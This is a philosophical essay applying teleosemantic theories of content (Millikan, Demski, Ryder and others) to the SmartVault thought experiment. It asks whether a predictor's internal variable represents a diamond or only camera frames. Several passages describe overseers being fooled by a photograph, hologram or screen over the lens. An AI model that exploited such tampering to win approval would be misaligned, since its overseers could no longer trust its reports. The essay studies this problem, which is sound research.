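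The last candidates are people. Some of them rate videos, and their job is to judge whether each video shows what the owner wants. They can do this well by the only standard available to them and still approve a video of a photograph of the diamond. The owner acts on the system's results and succeeds only if the diamond is still there. But the owner looks at pictures and never at *d*, and losing a diamond has no effect on the weights. This would change if the owner scrapped every predictor that had allowed a theft and copied the rest, or fine-tuned the network on what people later found in the vault.

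### Mallory on word embeddings

The fullest attempt to apply Millikan's theory to a real network is Fintan Mallory's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, a paper in *Mind & Language* that analyses an algorithm for turning words into lists of numbers, called embeddings. In a 2023 talk on the same project, Mallory concentrated on word2vec, which Tomáš Mikolov and colleagues introduced in 2013. Word2vec is a convenient test because it is simple, with none of the attention mechanisms or fine-tuning of later language models.

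*Dependency-Based Word Embeddings* sets out a common version of the algorithm, known as skip-gram with negative sampling:

1. Give every word *w* in the vocabulary a random vector $v_w$. Give it a second random vector for its appearances as a neighbour of other words. The vector for a neighbour *c* is $v_c$.
2. Go through a large body of text and collect pairs of words that occur near each other, such as *cat* and *purred*.
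3. For each real pair, make several false ones by keeping the first word and drawing the second at random. Common words come up more often, in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word 16 times as frequent as another comes up 8 times as often.
4. Multiply the two vectors of a pair together and convert the result into a probability that the pair is real. A product of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, and a product of −2 gives about 0.12.
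5. Adjust both vectors by gradient descent, to raise the probability for real pairs and lower it for false ones.

If $D$ is the collection of real pairs and $D'$ the collection of false ones, training maximises

$$\sum_{(w,c)\in D} \log \sigma(v_c \cdot v_w) \;+\; \sum_{(w,c)\in D'} \log \sigma(-v_c \cdot v_w), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Words that appear in similar contexts tend to get similar vectors. *Cat* and *kitten* both occur near *purred*, so training updates push their vectors in the same direction.

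Here the producer is the mechanism that supplies a word's vector, which training has shaped one word pair at a time. The consumer is the calculation in step 4, which combines this vector with the neighbour's vector to tell real pairs from false ones. The calculation succeeds when the vector for *cat* fits the contexts in which *cat* occurs.

Mallory concludes that the descriptive content of an embedding consists of facts about the contexts in which a word appears. On this view, the embedding for *cat* is about the word and its neighbours rather than about cats, even though people wrote many of the sentences containing the word because of something a cat did.

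He also argues that embeddings are what Millikan calls pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe a situation and direct a response to it. The beaver's splash is one, since it means both that there is danger and that the other beavers should dive. In word2vec, the directive is presumably something like *give these neighbours a high probability*.

According to Mallory, embeddings also meet Millikan's conditions for iconic representation, because transformations of the embeddings correspond to transformations of what they represent. When a bee dance is turned by ten degrees, for example, the direction it gives for the nectar also turns by ten degrees.

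Two details of this case bear on *d*. First, Mallory distinguishes the content of an embedding from the contents of its features. The variable *d* may be only one direction in a much larger pattern of activity, so knowing what the whole pattern represents wouldn't be enough to tell us what *d* represents. Second, Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018) point out in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness* that after training, people typically throw away the neighbour vectors and keep only the word vectors, which they then use in other programs. The original consumer no longer has the neighbour vectors it used, but on a historical theory the embedding can still have the content it acquired in training, at least until training with a new consumer gives it another.

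The parallel answer for the SmartVault is that *d* is about frames, because the predictor is trained to predict frames just as word2vec is trained to predict neighbouring words. The comparison is imperfect because a deep predictor may have dozens of layers between *d* and the forecast, and some of them may do more specific jobs. In word2vec, a single multiplication separates an embedding from the final score, so there can be no other consumer between them.

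### Demski's version

Abram Demski's LessWrong post *Teleosemantics!* brought the theory into discussions of AI alignment. In Demski's version, a symbol means whatever some process has optimised it to reflect accurately.

Demski was trying to improve on the common comparison between beliefs and maps. A map and its territory correspond to each other, and each carries as much information about the other, so neither correspondence nor shared information explains why only the map is about something. Demski's explanation is that the mapmaker changed the map to fit the territory, and not the other way round.

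This version has no separate consumer, so for the SmartVault one would ask what training optimised *d* to reflect without first finding a mechanism that uses it. But the loss contains no term that compares *d* with anything. Training adjusts *d* only to improve the forecast, so one still has to ask how *d* contributes to the forecast, which means looking at the parts of the network that use it. This supports one commenter's complaint that Demski's definition relies heavily on the word "reflect".

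Another commenter suspected a regress. To find out what a person's concept refers to, we may have to look at the goals of the people who shaped it, and then at whatever shaped the concepts those people used to frame their goals. Someone replied that some optimisation requires no mind. Evolution is the standard example. Gradient descent is a less clear example, because the updates are mechanical but a person chose the loss.

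Readers also pointed out that Demski had dealt only with symbols that people adjust to fit the world, and not with commands, which people follow by changing the world to fit them. Millikan's concept of pushmi-pullyu representations covers both directions of fit, which is an advantage when describing a state that helps steer a machine.

Lying is a harder case for the definition, as Demski admitted in the post. A liar chooses words for their effect on the listener, not for accuracy, so it is hard to tell from the definition what the lie means. One reader suggested that the message means different things to the speaker and to the listener. Millikan can explain lies more easily, because listeners generally respond successfully to a sentence when it is true, and a lie depends on that response.

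Demski thought that accuracy normally serves some larger purpose, as an accurate map helps a traveller. In principle, though, a process could optimise for accuracy alone. Its products would still be beliefs by Demski's definition, though it would be odd to find such a process. The SmartVault's predictor comes close. Its training optimises the accuracy of its frame forecasts, and the larger purpose of guarding the diamond belongs to the people who built it.

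## The argument that the predictor represents only frames

The predictor's training rewards accurate forecasts of frames, and Millikan's procedure takes a state's content from what its consumer needed in order to succeed. Together they give an argument that the variable *d*, which is high when the diamond is on the pedestal, is not about the diamond:

1. A variable represents the condition that explains how its consumer succeeded on the past occasions that gave the consumer its function.
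2. The consumer of *d* is the part of the network that turns internal variables into a forecast.
3. On those occasions, the consumer succeeded when its forecast matched the recorded frame.
4. The correspondence between *d* and the coming frame fully explains that match.
5. So *d* represents something about the coming frame, and not the diamond.

The conclusion allows that a variable may represent only part of a frame. One variable might correspond to the brightness of the back wall, and *d* to a diamond-shaped patch of pixels above the pedestal. The conclusion also allows that *d* may be a good guide to the diamond. Someone who could read *d* might use it to check on the diamond, just as doctors use the noise of the heart to check on the heart.

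Premise 1 is Millikan's theory, and anyone who rejects the theory can stop there.

The consumer in premise 2 is the output head, the strongest of the four candidates, although a layer between *d* and the output head might also qualify. When *d* is high, the output head raises the probability of frames that contain a diamond, which is the right response when such a frame is next.

Premise 3 hides a difference between training and natural selection. Selection preserves a trait because it succeeded, whereas gradient descent changes the weights mostly when the network fails. Suppose the network gives a probability *p* that the next frame will show a diamond, calculated from a score *u*, and the frame does show one. With $p = \sigma(u)$, the function that word2vec uses to turn a score into a probability, the gradient of the loss is

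$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = p - 1$$

This is −0.01 for a forecast of 0.99, and −0.99 for a forecast of 0.01. A good forecast therefore leaves the weights almost as they were. They stay that way because the forecasts match, just as the letter wheels in Arthur's lock stay in place once they show the right letter. This is one reply to the objection that success in training produces nothing and so can't give anything a function. In any case, training measures both success and failure against the frame.

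The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which relies on the rule that only the least detailed Normal explanation fixes content. The least detailed explanation of the forecast's success is that *d* was high when a frame with a diamond in it was coming. The diamond itself comes in only when we explain why *d* and the frame coincided. Millikan's defenders use the same rule to exclude the retinal image from the content of the frog's state, since the image explains only why that state coincided with food. It would therefore be hard for them to reject the rule for the predictor.

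The frog and the predictor both depend on images for their information, but they were rewarded differently. When the frog put out its tongue, it either got food or didn't, whereas the training program compared the predictor's forecast with another image. In this respect the predictor resembles the breeder's frogs, which survived only if they snapped at the right pattern.

### A diamond and a hologram

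The case of the glass copy showed that identical footage produces an identical network. A more general result doesn't require the footage to match frame by frame. Let *b* stand for the past frames, *a* for the planned actions, *f* for the future frame and θ for the network's weights. Training lowers the average loss

$$\bar L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(b,a,f)\sim P}\left[-\log p_\theta(f \mid b,a)\right]$$

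where *P* is the joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of past frames, actions and future frame. What is really on the pedestal, *x*, affects training only by affecting *P*:

$$P(b,a,f) = \sum_x P(x)\,P(b,a,f \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible *x*, so *x* doesn't appear in the result. Therefore, if two vaults have the same *P*, the average loss and the average update are the same in both for any set of weights.

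Suppose one vault contains a diamond and the other a perfect hologram of one, where "perfect" means that *P* is the same in both. Training on footage from each vault could produce different networks, because the footage from each is a separate random sample. But any given network is equally likely to result from either vault. If the samples and the random numbers used in training are also the same, the two networks are identical.

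More footage wouldn't help, as one can see by splitting the average loss into two parts:

$$\bar L(\theta) = H(f \mid b,a) + \mathbb{E}_{b,a}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(P(f \mid b,a)\,\|\,p_\theta(f \mid b,a)\right)\right]$$

The *H* term measures how unpredictable the footage is, which training can't change. The KL term falls to zero when the forecasts match the true probabilities. Suppose that after a certain plan the next frame shows a diamond 90% of the time, and the network only has to forecast whether a diamond will appear. The best forecast is 0.9, which gives an average loss of about 0.33, while a forecast of 0.5 gives about 0.69. These figures are the same in both vaults.

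A perfect hologram, however, would have to appear to respond to actions as a diamond does. A robot arm can close on a diamond and lift it, but it would pass straight through an ordinary hologram. If the footage includes that plan, a hologram that doesn't rise with the arm will produce different frames and therefore a different loss. Footage of a wider range of actions therefore rules out more substitutes, but it can't rule out all of them, because a screen over the lens could show the right frame after every plan in the data.

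This proves that any given set of weights has the same loss in both vaults, and that nobody could work out from the weights alone which vault a network came from. To conclude that *d* represents the same thing in both networks, we would also have to assume that content depends only on a system's present physical makeup. Teleosemanticists think it also depends on history.

If one pond had flies and another had beetles that looked the same to frogs and were just as nourishing, selection could produce identical frogs in both. On Martínez's account, on which the frog represents a natural kind, the same brain state would mean *fly* in one pond and *beetle* in the other, while on Millikan's it would mean *food* in both. Someone could likewise accept everything in the last few paragraphs and still hold that *d* represents a diamond in one network and a hologram in the other.

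The hologram is more useful as a test of premise 4. A frog still gets fed if a beetle replaces the fly, but not if a projected image does, which suggests that it needed food. If a hologram replaces the diamond, the predictor's forecast still matches the frame. If the diamond stays but the lamp fails, a forecast that the frame will show a diamond is wrong. The same test therefore assigns distal content to the frog's state and proximal content to *d*.

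But the test concerns what a mechanism could have succeeded with, whereas a Normal explanation describes how it did succeed. When a forecast of a diamond came true, the diamond in the vault had nearly always reflected light into the lens. A defender of distal content can reply that the explanation should include this cause of the frames.

### Warsaw and Kraków

Philosophers have discussed a similar argument about large language models, which begin their training by predicting text. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news doesn't spread widely. For a short while, most people still complete the sentence "the capital city of Poland is" with "Warsaw". A language model trained before the change does the same.

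"Warsaw" is now a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict the next word that people will write, because people's habits haven't changed. Williams argues that the model's training history determines which task it has. In pre-training, the first stage, the loss compares the model's prediction with the word that actually came next, so training would not discourage a false continuation if it were the likeliest one. A purely pre-trained model therefore has the task of predicting text. Williams thinks later training on human ratings of helpfulness and honesty can change the task.

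The hologram in the vault serves the same purpose as the move to Kraków. In both cases the fact changes while the record stays the same, and a prediction succeeds if it matches the record. Text can misrepresent the facts because its writers are ignorant or out of date, whereas a camera has no beliefs, so its frames mislead only if someone interferes with the scene or the lens. Frames may therefore be a more reliable guide to diamonds than text is to capitals. That doesn't affect the argument, because the loss compares the forecast with the frame, however reliable the frame is.

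Williams leaves open the possibility that some states inside a pre-trained model are about the world rather than text. A model might use a representation of the true capitals to predict what a particular writer would say. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might find the right answer first and then replace it with a likely mistake. Its final task would be to predict text, but the earlier step would have the function of matching the world. The model might instead go straight from one set of words to another, with no such step.

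Williams proposes an experiment to find out. "Australia" may occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", its capital, and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a layer's activity to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately to fit the patterns of words more closely, to see which adjustment improves the model's predictions more. In a similar experiment in 2023, Chen and colleagues shifted two language models' internal activity towards or away from a city's true latitude and longitude. Shifting it away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while shifting it closer helped only a little. But Williams points out that they scored the answers on whether they were true, when a purely pre-trained model should be scored on how probable its answers are. They also didn't test the rival explanation that the models were using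 patterns of words.

One could run the same kind of test on *d*, using footage in which the image doesn't match the diamond's real position. Shifting a variable near the output towards the coming frame would almost certainly help more than shifting it towards the diamond's real position. The reverse might be true in an earlier layer, where the network may still be inferring what is in the room. Williams's point therefore weakens premise 2, because a layer that uses *d* to compute the view of the room might count as its consumer. The argument looks stronger for variables near the output than for those several steps earlier.

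*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper presented at a machine learning conference in 2026, goes further than Williams. It concludes that the features of pre-trained models represent co-occurrence statistics (facts about which words appear together), and that further training redirects them towards what people believe. This is close to Mallory's conclusion about word embeddings. The paper adds that a system can be competent about the world without representing it, at least as far as understanding is concerned. If so, the predictor could be very good at anticipating events in the vault even though none of its variables is about the diamond.

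*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that people often talk about things they know only through other people's words, so the fact that language models have only indirect contact with the world does not explain these results. The paper identifies a different difficulty, which is whether a model has functions that are directed at particular things in the world and that representations of those things help it perform. The question for the vault is therefore whether any part of the predictor has a function that involves the diamond, not how many steps separate the two.

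Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolved to do things like feed and flee, and that it loses its explanatory force when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. A similar objection would apply to a system selected for predicting images. That objection wouldn't show that *d* represents the diamond, but if teleosemantics doesn't apply to predictors, it can't show that *d* represents the frame either.

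### Recordings of whole lives

One might think the trouble is that the predictor has too little data. A camera shows a flat picture from one angle, while a frog has a body and moves around in the world it sees. In the 2023 version of *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an imaginary system that removes this limitation. Scientists fit millions of people at birth with an implant called a sensorigraph, which perfectly records everything its wearer perceives and every movement the wearer makes. They then train a network, the S-model, on these recordings:

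1. The recordings are cut into short pieces, for instance of five seconds each.
2. An encoder turns the pieces so far into a vector of numbers.
3. A decoder turns the vector into a prediction of the next piece.
4. Training compares the prediction with the next piece and adjusts the network.

After training, the S-model could take a few moments of somebody's experience and continue them indefinitely, with sights, sounds and movements that nobody could tell from a real recording. Its states for words would be richly connected to its states for shapes, sounds and actions. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this sensorimotor grounding. They argue that it doesn't amount to referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing in the world it is about. The S-model learns from recordings of other people's interactions with the world, and its training compares those recordings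 only with one another.

They accept that the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and would probably make the S-model more capable than a language model, but they see this as a difference of degree. The SmartVault's predictor, with one camera and a list of planned actions, has much poorer data than the S-model, but both have the same kind of training objective. If premise 3 is true of the predictor, it is also true of the S-model, with a piece of recorded experience in place of a frame.

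Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that rich data alone doesn't settle whether the S-model represents anything outside its recordings, but they don't claim that it never could. In a more recent post about the paper, they write that a model that receives pixels "still needs the right learning history to represent more than patterns in pixel space". They also suggest, more tentatively, that training on prediction alone can sometimes supply that history. They would therefore probably accept premise 3 but might reject premise 4.

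### Content that lies in the future

If the argument is right, *d* represents a frame that the camera hasn't yet taken. Millikan's theory allows this, though a purely causal theory would not. It is still odd, because perception normally seems to be about what is already there.

The oddity is smaller during training than it looks. The engineers have already recorded the footage, so the "future" frame is on disk when the network makes its forecast and comes later only in the order of the film. In the variational autoencoder, that frame even helps to produce the vector *z*, because during training the network draws *z* from *q*, the distribution that takes the actual outcome into account. The coming frame was therefore among the causes of *z* on the occasions that fix content. Once the network is in use, it has to produce *z* from past frames and planned actions alone.

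Millikan's theory doesn't require this support. In *Naturalizing Intentionality* (2014), Millikan also applies mapping rules to representations of purposes. Such a representation maps onto a state it has the function of helping to bring about, so the state is normally in the future.

A forecast isn't a purpose, since nothing in the predictor's training makes the forecast come true. But some of the theory's standard examples of description also seem to concern the future. Bees that follow a dance benefit only if there is nectar when they arrive. If a cow eats the flowers while the bees are on their way, the bees go hungry, even though the dance was accurate when performed. The frog also needs the fly to be within reach when its tongue gets there, a moment after the state that triggers the snap. If the consumer's success fixes content, then strictly speaking these states are about the near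 future, and *d* differs from them only in how far ahead its content is.

Past frames also seldom make the next frame certain, which would be a problem for Dretske's theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske held that a state indicates a condition only if, given suitable background conditions, the condition is certain to hold when the state occurs. Millikan's theory doesn't require a signal to be reliable, so it avoids this problem.

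Uncertainty makes the content harder to specify. Suppose a faulty lamp leaves 30% of frames dark at random, so that the best forecast always gives a 0.7 chance of seeing the diamond. If *d* represents the coming frame, it is at least partly wrong whenever the lamp fails, whereas if it represents how often such frames follow, it is right every time. Each calculation of the loss uses a single frame, which favours the first reading, but training selects weights that do well over many frames, which favours the second. Millikan's procedure doesn't clearly determine which reading is correct. Premise 5 may therefore need a small change, to say that *d* represents either the coming frame or the statistics of such frames, though on both readings the content is about frames and not the diamond.

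A last difficulty comes from Millikan's later work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds there that a representation produced in the Normal way always carries natural information about its content. *d* carries information about the coming frame, but that information depends on the room. The past frames show where the diamond is, and the diamond's position and the planned actions help determine what the camera will record next. In the vault with the real diamond, *d* would not have matched the coming frames so well if it hadn't also matched the diamond.

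## The reply that a variable can represent the cause of the frames

Someone who thinks *d* represents the diamond can accept that the predictor's output is about frames, because *d* may be several layers before the output. The argument assumed that the correspondence between *d* and the coming frame fully explains why the forecasts succeeded. Perhaps they succeeded because *d* matched the diamond and the later layers matched the way a camera turns a room into an image.

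A simplified network shows how this could work. Its early layers estimate how far the diamond is to one side of the camera's line of sight, *X*, and how far away it is along that line, *Z*. Its later layers use these numbers to calculate how many pixels from the centre of the image the diamond will appear:

$$u = F\,\frac{X}{Z}$$

*F* depends on the lens. If it is 1,000, a diamond half a metre to the side and two metres away appears 250 pixels from the centre. If the plan moves the camera back another two metres, the distance in the image falls to 125 pixels.

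These forecasts are right because *X* and *Z* fit the diamond's position and the formula fits the camera. A forecast could also be right because two errors cancel out. If *X* were twice what it should be on one occasion, and the later layers happened to use 500 for *F*, the answer would still be 250. *A Bet With Peacocke* (Millikan 2021) describes the same kind of luck in bees. A dance might indicate a spot to the east of the nectar, and an east wind might then blow the bees onto the nectar. Such successes don't affect what the dance represents, because dances haven't generally led bees to nectar this way.

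If *X* were always doubled and *F* always halved, there would be no error, only a different unit of length. How the later layers use the variable determines what it has to match. Experiments have to settle whether real networks contain variables like *X* and *Z*, and researchers have looked for similar ones in networks trained on board games.

### Minimal and general explanations

Suppose a network does contain such a variable. We can explain its past success in terms of either the diamond's position or the coming frame. On Millikan's theory, the variable's content depends on which of these is the Normal explanation.

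Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013), in the *Introduction* to a collection of essays on Millikan, describe Normal conditions as those that must appear in "a minimal, general explanation" of past success. Millikan puts more weight on generality. In her reply to Peacocke, she asks for an explanation that "covers the relevant past cases univocally", meaning it explains most of them in the same way.

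A minimal explanation favours the frame, since the diamond comes in only when we explain why the variable and the frame coincided.

A supporter of Millikan can't easily dismiss this explanation as trivial while accepting Millikan's explanation of the frog. To say that the forecast matched the frame because the variable matched the frame is close to saying that the forecast succeeded because it succeeded. But Millikan's explanation, that the frog got food because there was food where it snapped, also explains little.

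### Fifty cameras

Generality may favour the view that the network represents the diamond if the network has to forecast more than one view of the vault. Suppose engineers train the predictor to forecast the view from any of fifty cameras in the vault, and the diamond stays in one place for a thousand moments. A single variable, *x*, gives the diamond's position in the room and contributes to all 50,000 forecasts.

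The frames differ from one another. Some show the diamond from above, some show it through bars, and some show only the back of a guard who is standing in the way. The explanation in terms of the diamond is the same every time: *x* matched its position. If *x* represents frames instead, its content seems to be an enormous disjunction:

$$(c_1, t_1, f_{1,1}) \;\text{ or }\; (c_1, t_2, f_{1,2}) \;\text{ or }\; \dots \;\text{ or }\; (c_{50}, t_{1000}, f_{50,1000})$$

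Each item specifies which frame a particular camera records at a particular moment. A list of frames alone would be too permissive, because *x* would count as correct even if camera 1 recorded camera 2's view.

This list also doesn't cover a fifty-first camera. Saul Kripke raised a similar problem about arithmetic. Someone who has only added numbers below 57 might have been following the rule for "quus", which gives the same answers as addition for those numbers and different answers for larger ones. Past cases alone don't determine which rule to follow next. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, thinks Millikan has answered this problem for teleosemantics, in work that includes *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). Her answer is that the rule has to help explain past success. The rule "*x* matches the diamond's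 position" does so, and it also covers the new camera.

Bergman also argues that if a state feeds into many different inferences, its content may be a condition that helps with every use the system makes of the state. The content can't be whatever makes one particular response succeed. Bergman is thinking of human beliefs, but the diamond's position also helps with every use of *x*, which supports the view that *x* represents the diamond.

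However, someone who favours frames doesn't need a list. Millikan explains how a single description can cover things that look very different. If one identical twin plays the violin and the other the clarinet, they get calluses in different places, but every callus has the function of protecting the skin underneath. One could likewise say that *x* always matched whatever frame came next, in the sense that the later layers turned *x* into a correct forecast. This covers all 50,000 cases, but only by repeating that the forecasts were correct.

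A better proposal is that *x* represents a pattern in the frames, namely that every camera will show what it would if there were a diamond at that position. This covers the fifty-first camera and explains why the forecasts succeeded. The pattern also holds in a vault with a perfect hologram.

### Peacocke's reduced content

Christopher Peacocke raised a similar difficulty for Millikan. A belief has many consequences, and only some of them ever affect the believer. For example, someone may believe something about all stars, including those too distant for their light ever to reach us. Millikan has to explain why the belief is about all stars, and not just the part of its subject matter that can affect the believer. Peacocke called this smaller content "reduced". The pattern in the frames is also a reduced content, since it includes only the consequences of the diamond's position that reach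 a camera.

Millikan replies that the mechanisms that produce beliefs have no systematic way of matching them to only those consequences that will later affect the believer, and that the mechanisms that use beliefs wouldn't need such a match. This is persuasive for people, whose beliefs can affect them in countless ways, but less so for the predictor, whose later layers use *x* only to forecast frames.

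Millikan also notes that most general beliefs are about small groups of things, such as whether all the cookies have been eaten. Every member of such a group can matter, and the rule these cases establish then extends to beliefs about distant stars. Some of the vault's footage, such as videos in which a robot arm lifts the diamond or scratches a window with it, might play the same role, giving *x* a content about a real, solid object that it keeps in videos where nothing touches the diamond. But the reduced content fits this footage too, because solidity affected training only by changing the frames.

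Another of Millikan's replies seems to count against the claim that the network represents the diamond. Peter Godfrey-Smith considered a state that responds to one thing and is useful only because that thing shares a cause with another. On Millikan's theory, the state represents the other thing, however far it is from anything the producer can detect. For example, the kimu respond to the dawn light and represent the absence of predators. As Ryder and colleagues report, Millikan sees no general problem here and compares such cases to ordinary beliefs about the future. In the vault, the past frames and the coming frame share a cause in the room. So the theory allows a state to represent one effect of a common cause and not the cause itself.

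With a single fixed camera, then, the frame explanation is simpler and just as general. With fifty cameras, generality rules out the list of frames but not the pattern in possible frames. Millikan's wording leaves open whether that pattern is simpler than an object in a room, and how much weight to give simplicity when it conflicts with generality.

### Learning new cues

Another argument that *x* represents the diamond starts from what causes *x*. Bergman imagines a frog that learns that small dark things are unpleasant to swallow after the pop of an air gun, so it stops responding to them after a pop. If its inner state meant *small dark moving thing*, the frog would now fail to represent some things that were there, and learning would have made it worse at representing. Bergman finds it more natural to say that the state meant *fly* or *edible thing* all along.

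The predictor also learns new cues during training. At first *x* might depend on a bright patch above the pedestal. Later it might also depend on the diamond's shadow when a guard blocks the view, but not on the diamond's reflection in a polished door. These changes are a good reason to deny that *x* represents any particular pattern in the past frames, but *x* could still represent the coming frames, because each new cue also improved the forecasts.

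Even the first conclusion is open to doubt. Bergman reports Peter Schulte's suggestion that the content of the frog's state might have changed each time the state's triggers did. Once training ends, the set of cues that the predictor's weights can exploit stops changing.

### The two vaults again

On theories that make content depend on actual history, *x* can have different contents in the diamond vault and the hologram vault, even if the two networks have identical weights. In *On Swampkinds* (2014), Millikan says that a man can think about his wife partly because she helped cause his disposition to think of her. Similarly, the diamond helped cause one network's weights, and the hologram helped cause the other's.

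On its own, this begs the question. The frames also helped cause the weights, so in each vault the history is consistent with *x* representing either the frames or their cause. Similarly, the state of the breeder's frogs represents a pattern on the retina even if real flies caused it every time. Someone who thinks *x* represents frames can accept every fact about the diamond's role and still say the two networks represent the same thing.

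History is more useful when combined with the argument from the fifty cameras. If that argument succeeds, *x* represents whatever is at a certain position and accounts for all the views. We can then use each network's history to identify this as a diamond in one vault and a hologram in the other. If the engineers moved the first network into the second vault, *x* would misrepresent the room, even if every forecast were perfect.

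*x* could still represent something at that position without representing a diamond. Ryder (2006), in *On thinking of kinds*, argues that Millikan's basic theory has trouble explaining how a state can represent a kind of thing. Water is useful to animals because it is clear, liquid and drinkable, but a substance with a different chemical makeup could have all these properties, so it is unclear why an animal's state should represent water and not just those properties. Similarly, the properties that explain the predictor's success are the diamond's position, its shape and the way it reflects light, and the cameras could not distinguish a perfect hologram from the diamond by any of these.

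### Predictive processing in brains

Some philosophers have argued that brains trained by prediction represent the outside world. They start from predictive processing, a theory on which the brain is a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below it, and the lowest predicts sensory signals. When a prediction is wrong, an error signal passes upwards and the models adjust. An animal can also reduce the error by acting to make the prediction come true.

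Stephen Mann and Ross Pain apply Millikan's theory to the signals that pass between these models. For a prediction, the higher model is the producer and the one below is the consumer. They say that a model's function is, at a minimum, to reduce prediction error. Following the philosopher Jakob Hohwy, they hold that a model reduces its errors over the long term exactly when it comes to carry more information about the world. They conclude that one can equally well describe its function as representing the world accurately, which leaves room for distal content.

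In one of their examples, someone wakes at night, sees a sinister figure in the corner, turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair. They hold that the brain's signals represented a sinister figure and were wrong. This description is natural because the person was mistaken about the room, even though the guess fitted what was visible. On the rival view, the error was in the prediction of what the light would reveal.

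The step from reducing error to representing the world is too quick. Two effects can always occur together without both being functions. The heart thumps whenever it pumps, for example, but only pumping is its function. If learning preserved a model only because it reduced error, carrying information about the world might be just the means by which the model reduced it. Mann and Pain's account is not entirely settled on this point. They say in one place that a prediction describes the lever a rat has learned to press, and in another that it describes the sensory input the lower model is about to receive.

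The rat's behaviour gives them a better argument. Its model of the lever lasted because it helped the rat press the lever and get food. They also discuss an experiment in which monkeys judged which way a display of dots was moving. A correct answer earned a drink, but the monkeys could instead choose a smaller, certain drink, and they did so more often when the dots were harder to judge. In both cases learning depended on what the animal got, not only on whether its senses matched a prediction. The SmartVault's predictor gets no food or drink, and the plans it helps select don't change its weights.

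Mann and Pain think that the models themselves, as opposed to the signals between them, represent the world by resembling its structure. That part of their view doesn't require rewards, but it relies on a different theory of content from Millikan's.

### Ryder's matching cells

Ryder's own theory comes closer to implying that the predictor has a variable about the diamond. It concerns pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cerebral cortex. Each has several main dendrites, branches that collect signals from other cells. Ryder hypothesizes that every dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's activity as each of the others.

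Because the dendrites receive different signals, they can match consistently only if those signals are related. Suppose one dendrite has connections from a green-ball detector and a beak detector, and another has connections from a whistle detector and a feather detector. A green ball and a whistle may occur together once by chance, but when the ball later appears alone, the dendrites don't match and those connections weaken. Beaks and feathers regularly occur together, so their connections grow stronger. The cell comes to respond to birds, because birds are the reason beaks and feathers occur together. Ryder calls a thing that explains such a pattern a source of correlation.

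A tendency to respond to birds isn't enough to represent them. To explain what else it takes, Ryder imagines a machine that wanders around making small models of the objects it comes across. It takes a mould of an object, shrinks the mould and fills it with a substance that hardens. If it comes across the *Spirit of St. Louis*, the plane Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic, it makes a model of that plane, even if nobody intended it to. The model represents the plane because the plane was its template. It represents the plane's shape and not its density because the designers built the machine to copy shapes.

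By the same reasoning, the content of a cell depends on what it tuned to and on what the cortex evolved to do. Ryder argues that natural selection favoured these cells because they tune to sources of correlation, which makes prediction much more powerful. A cell for tigers can respond to a twitching tail or a footprint. A cell can also respond in error. If a dog in poor light sets off a cell that is tuning to cats, and the dendrites match less well as a result, the dog is not part of what the cell represents.

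This theory gives a clear reason to say that the network represents the diamond rather than the frames. The diamond explains both the frames and the correlation between views from the fifty cameras. In the other vault, the source of the correlation is the hologram, so the two networks represent different things. If the footage showed a diamond on some days and a glass copy on others, and both helped *x* to develop, *x* would be what Ryder calls equivocal, because it would treat two kinds as one.

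It is much less clear that training gives *x* the function Ryder's theory requires. Gradient descent exploits any regularity that reduces the loss. If a guard happened to move the diamond at noon every day, the network could improve its predictions by using the clock in the corner of the image. Ryder argues that brain cells evolved specifically to find sources of correlation, but nothing in gradient descent favours such sources over other patterns.

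Ryder's model-making machine shows that a system doesn't have to be alive to have the right function, because engineers can supply it. If they chose the predictor's design so that it would discover the objects behind the images, *x* might represent the diamond. If they wanted only good forecasts, the case for this is weaker. In a brain, the function comes from evolution, which favoured better prediction because it helped animals live and reproduce. Ryder's theory therefore needs either an organism or a designer, and content that comes from a designer's purpose may depend on people as much as the meaning of a dial does.

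### Accepting more than one content

Bergman thinks philosophers may be wrong to look for a single answer, at least for simple states such as the frog's. They disagree about what the state's content should be, as well as how to derive it. Bergman thinks the best explanation of this disagreement is that the state has several contents. It can represent a small dark moving thing, a fly and food, since each helps explain how earlier frogs succeeded. It doesn't represent a distant helicopter, which had nothing to do with their success.

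On this view, *x* could represent both the diamond's position and the pattern in the frames. In normal conditions it would represent both correctly. If a photograph covered the lens, *x* could still represent the frames correctly but be wrong about the diamond. In *Living with semantic indeterminacy*, Bergman (2024) accepts that a representation can then be correct to some degree, and in some respects but not others. Since most philosophers think a statement is either true or not, Bergman suggests that correctness may differ from truth.

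In 2021 Bergman supported this view by comparing it with vagueness. People use the word "bald" successfully even though it has no exact boundary. By 2024 Bergman had concluded that vagueness is probably a different phenomenon and offers the view little support, though the argument from disagreement doesn't depend on the comparison.

We can accept that a state has several contents and still distinguish between them. Drawing on Martínez's work, Bergman suggests giving each content one score for how reliably the state indicates it and another for how well it explains the resulting behaviour. For the frog, *small dark moving thing* scores higher on the first and *fly* on the second.

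The two scores can also conflict for the predictor. Suppose 30% of plans switch off the lamp, and *x* gives the diamond's position correctly 99% of the time. The next frame will show the diamond at that position only about 69% of the time, so *x* is a better indicator of the diamond than of its appearance in the frame. But training rewards accurate prediction of the frame. A variable next to the output would instead go low when the lamp was about to go off, even with the diamond still in place. For that variable, the frame does better on both scores, so there is little reason to call the variable's content indeterminate.

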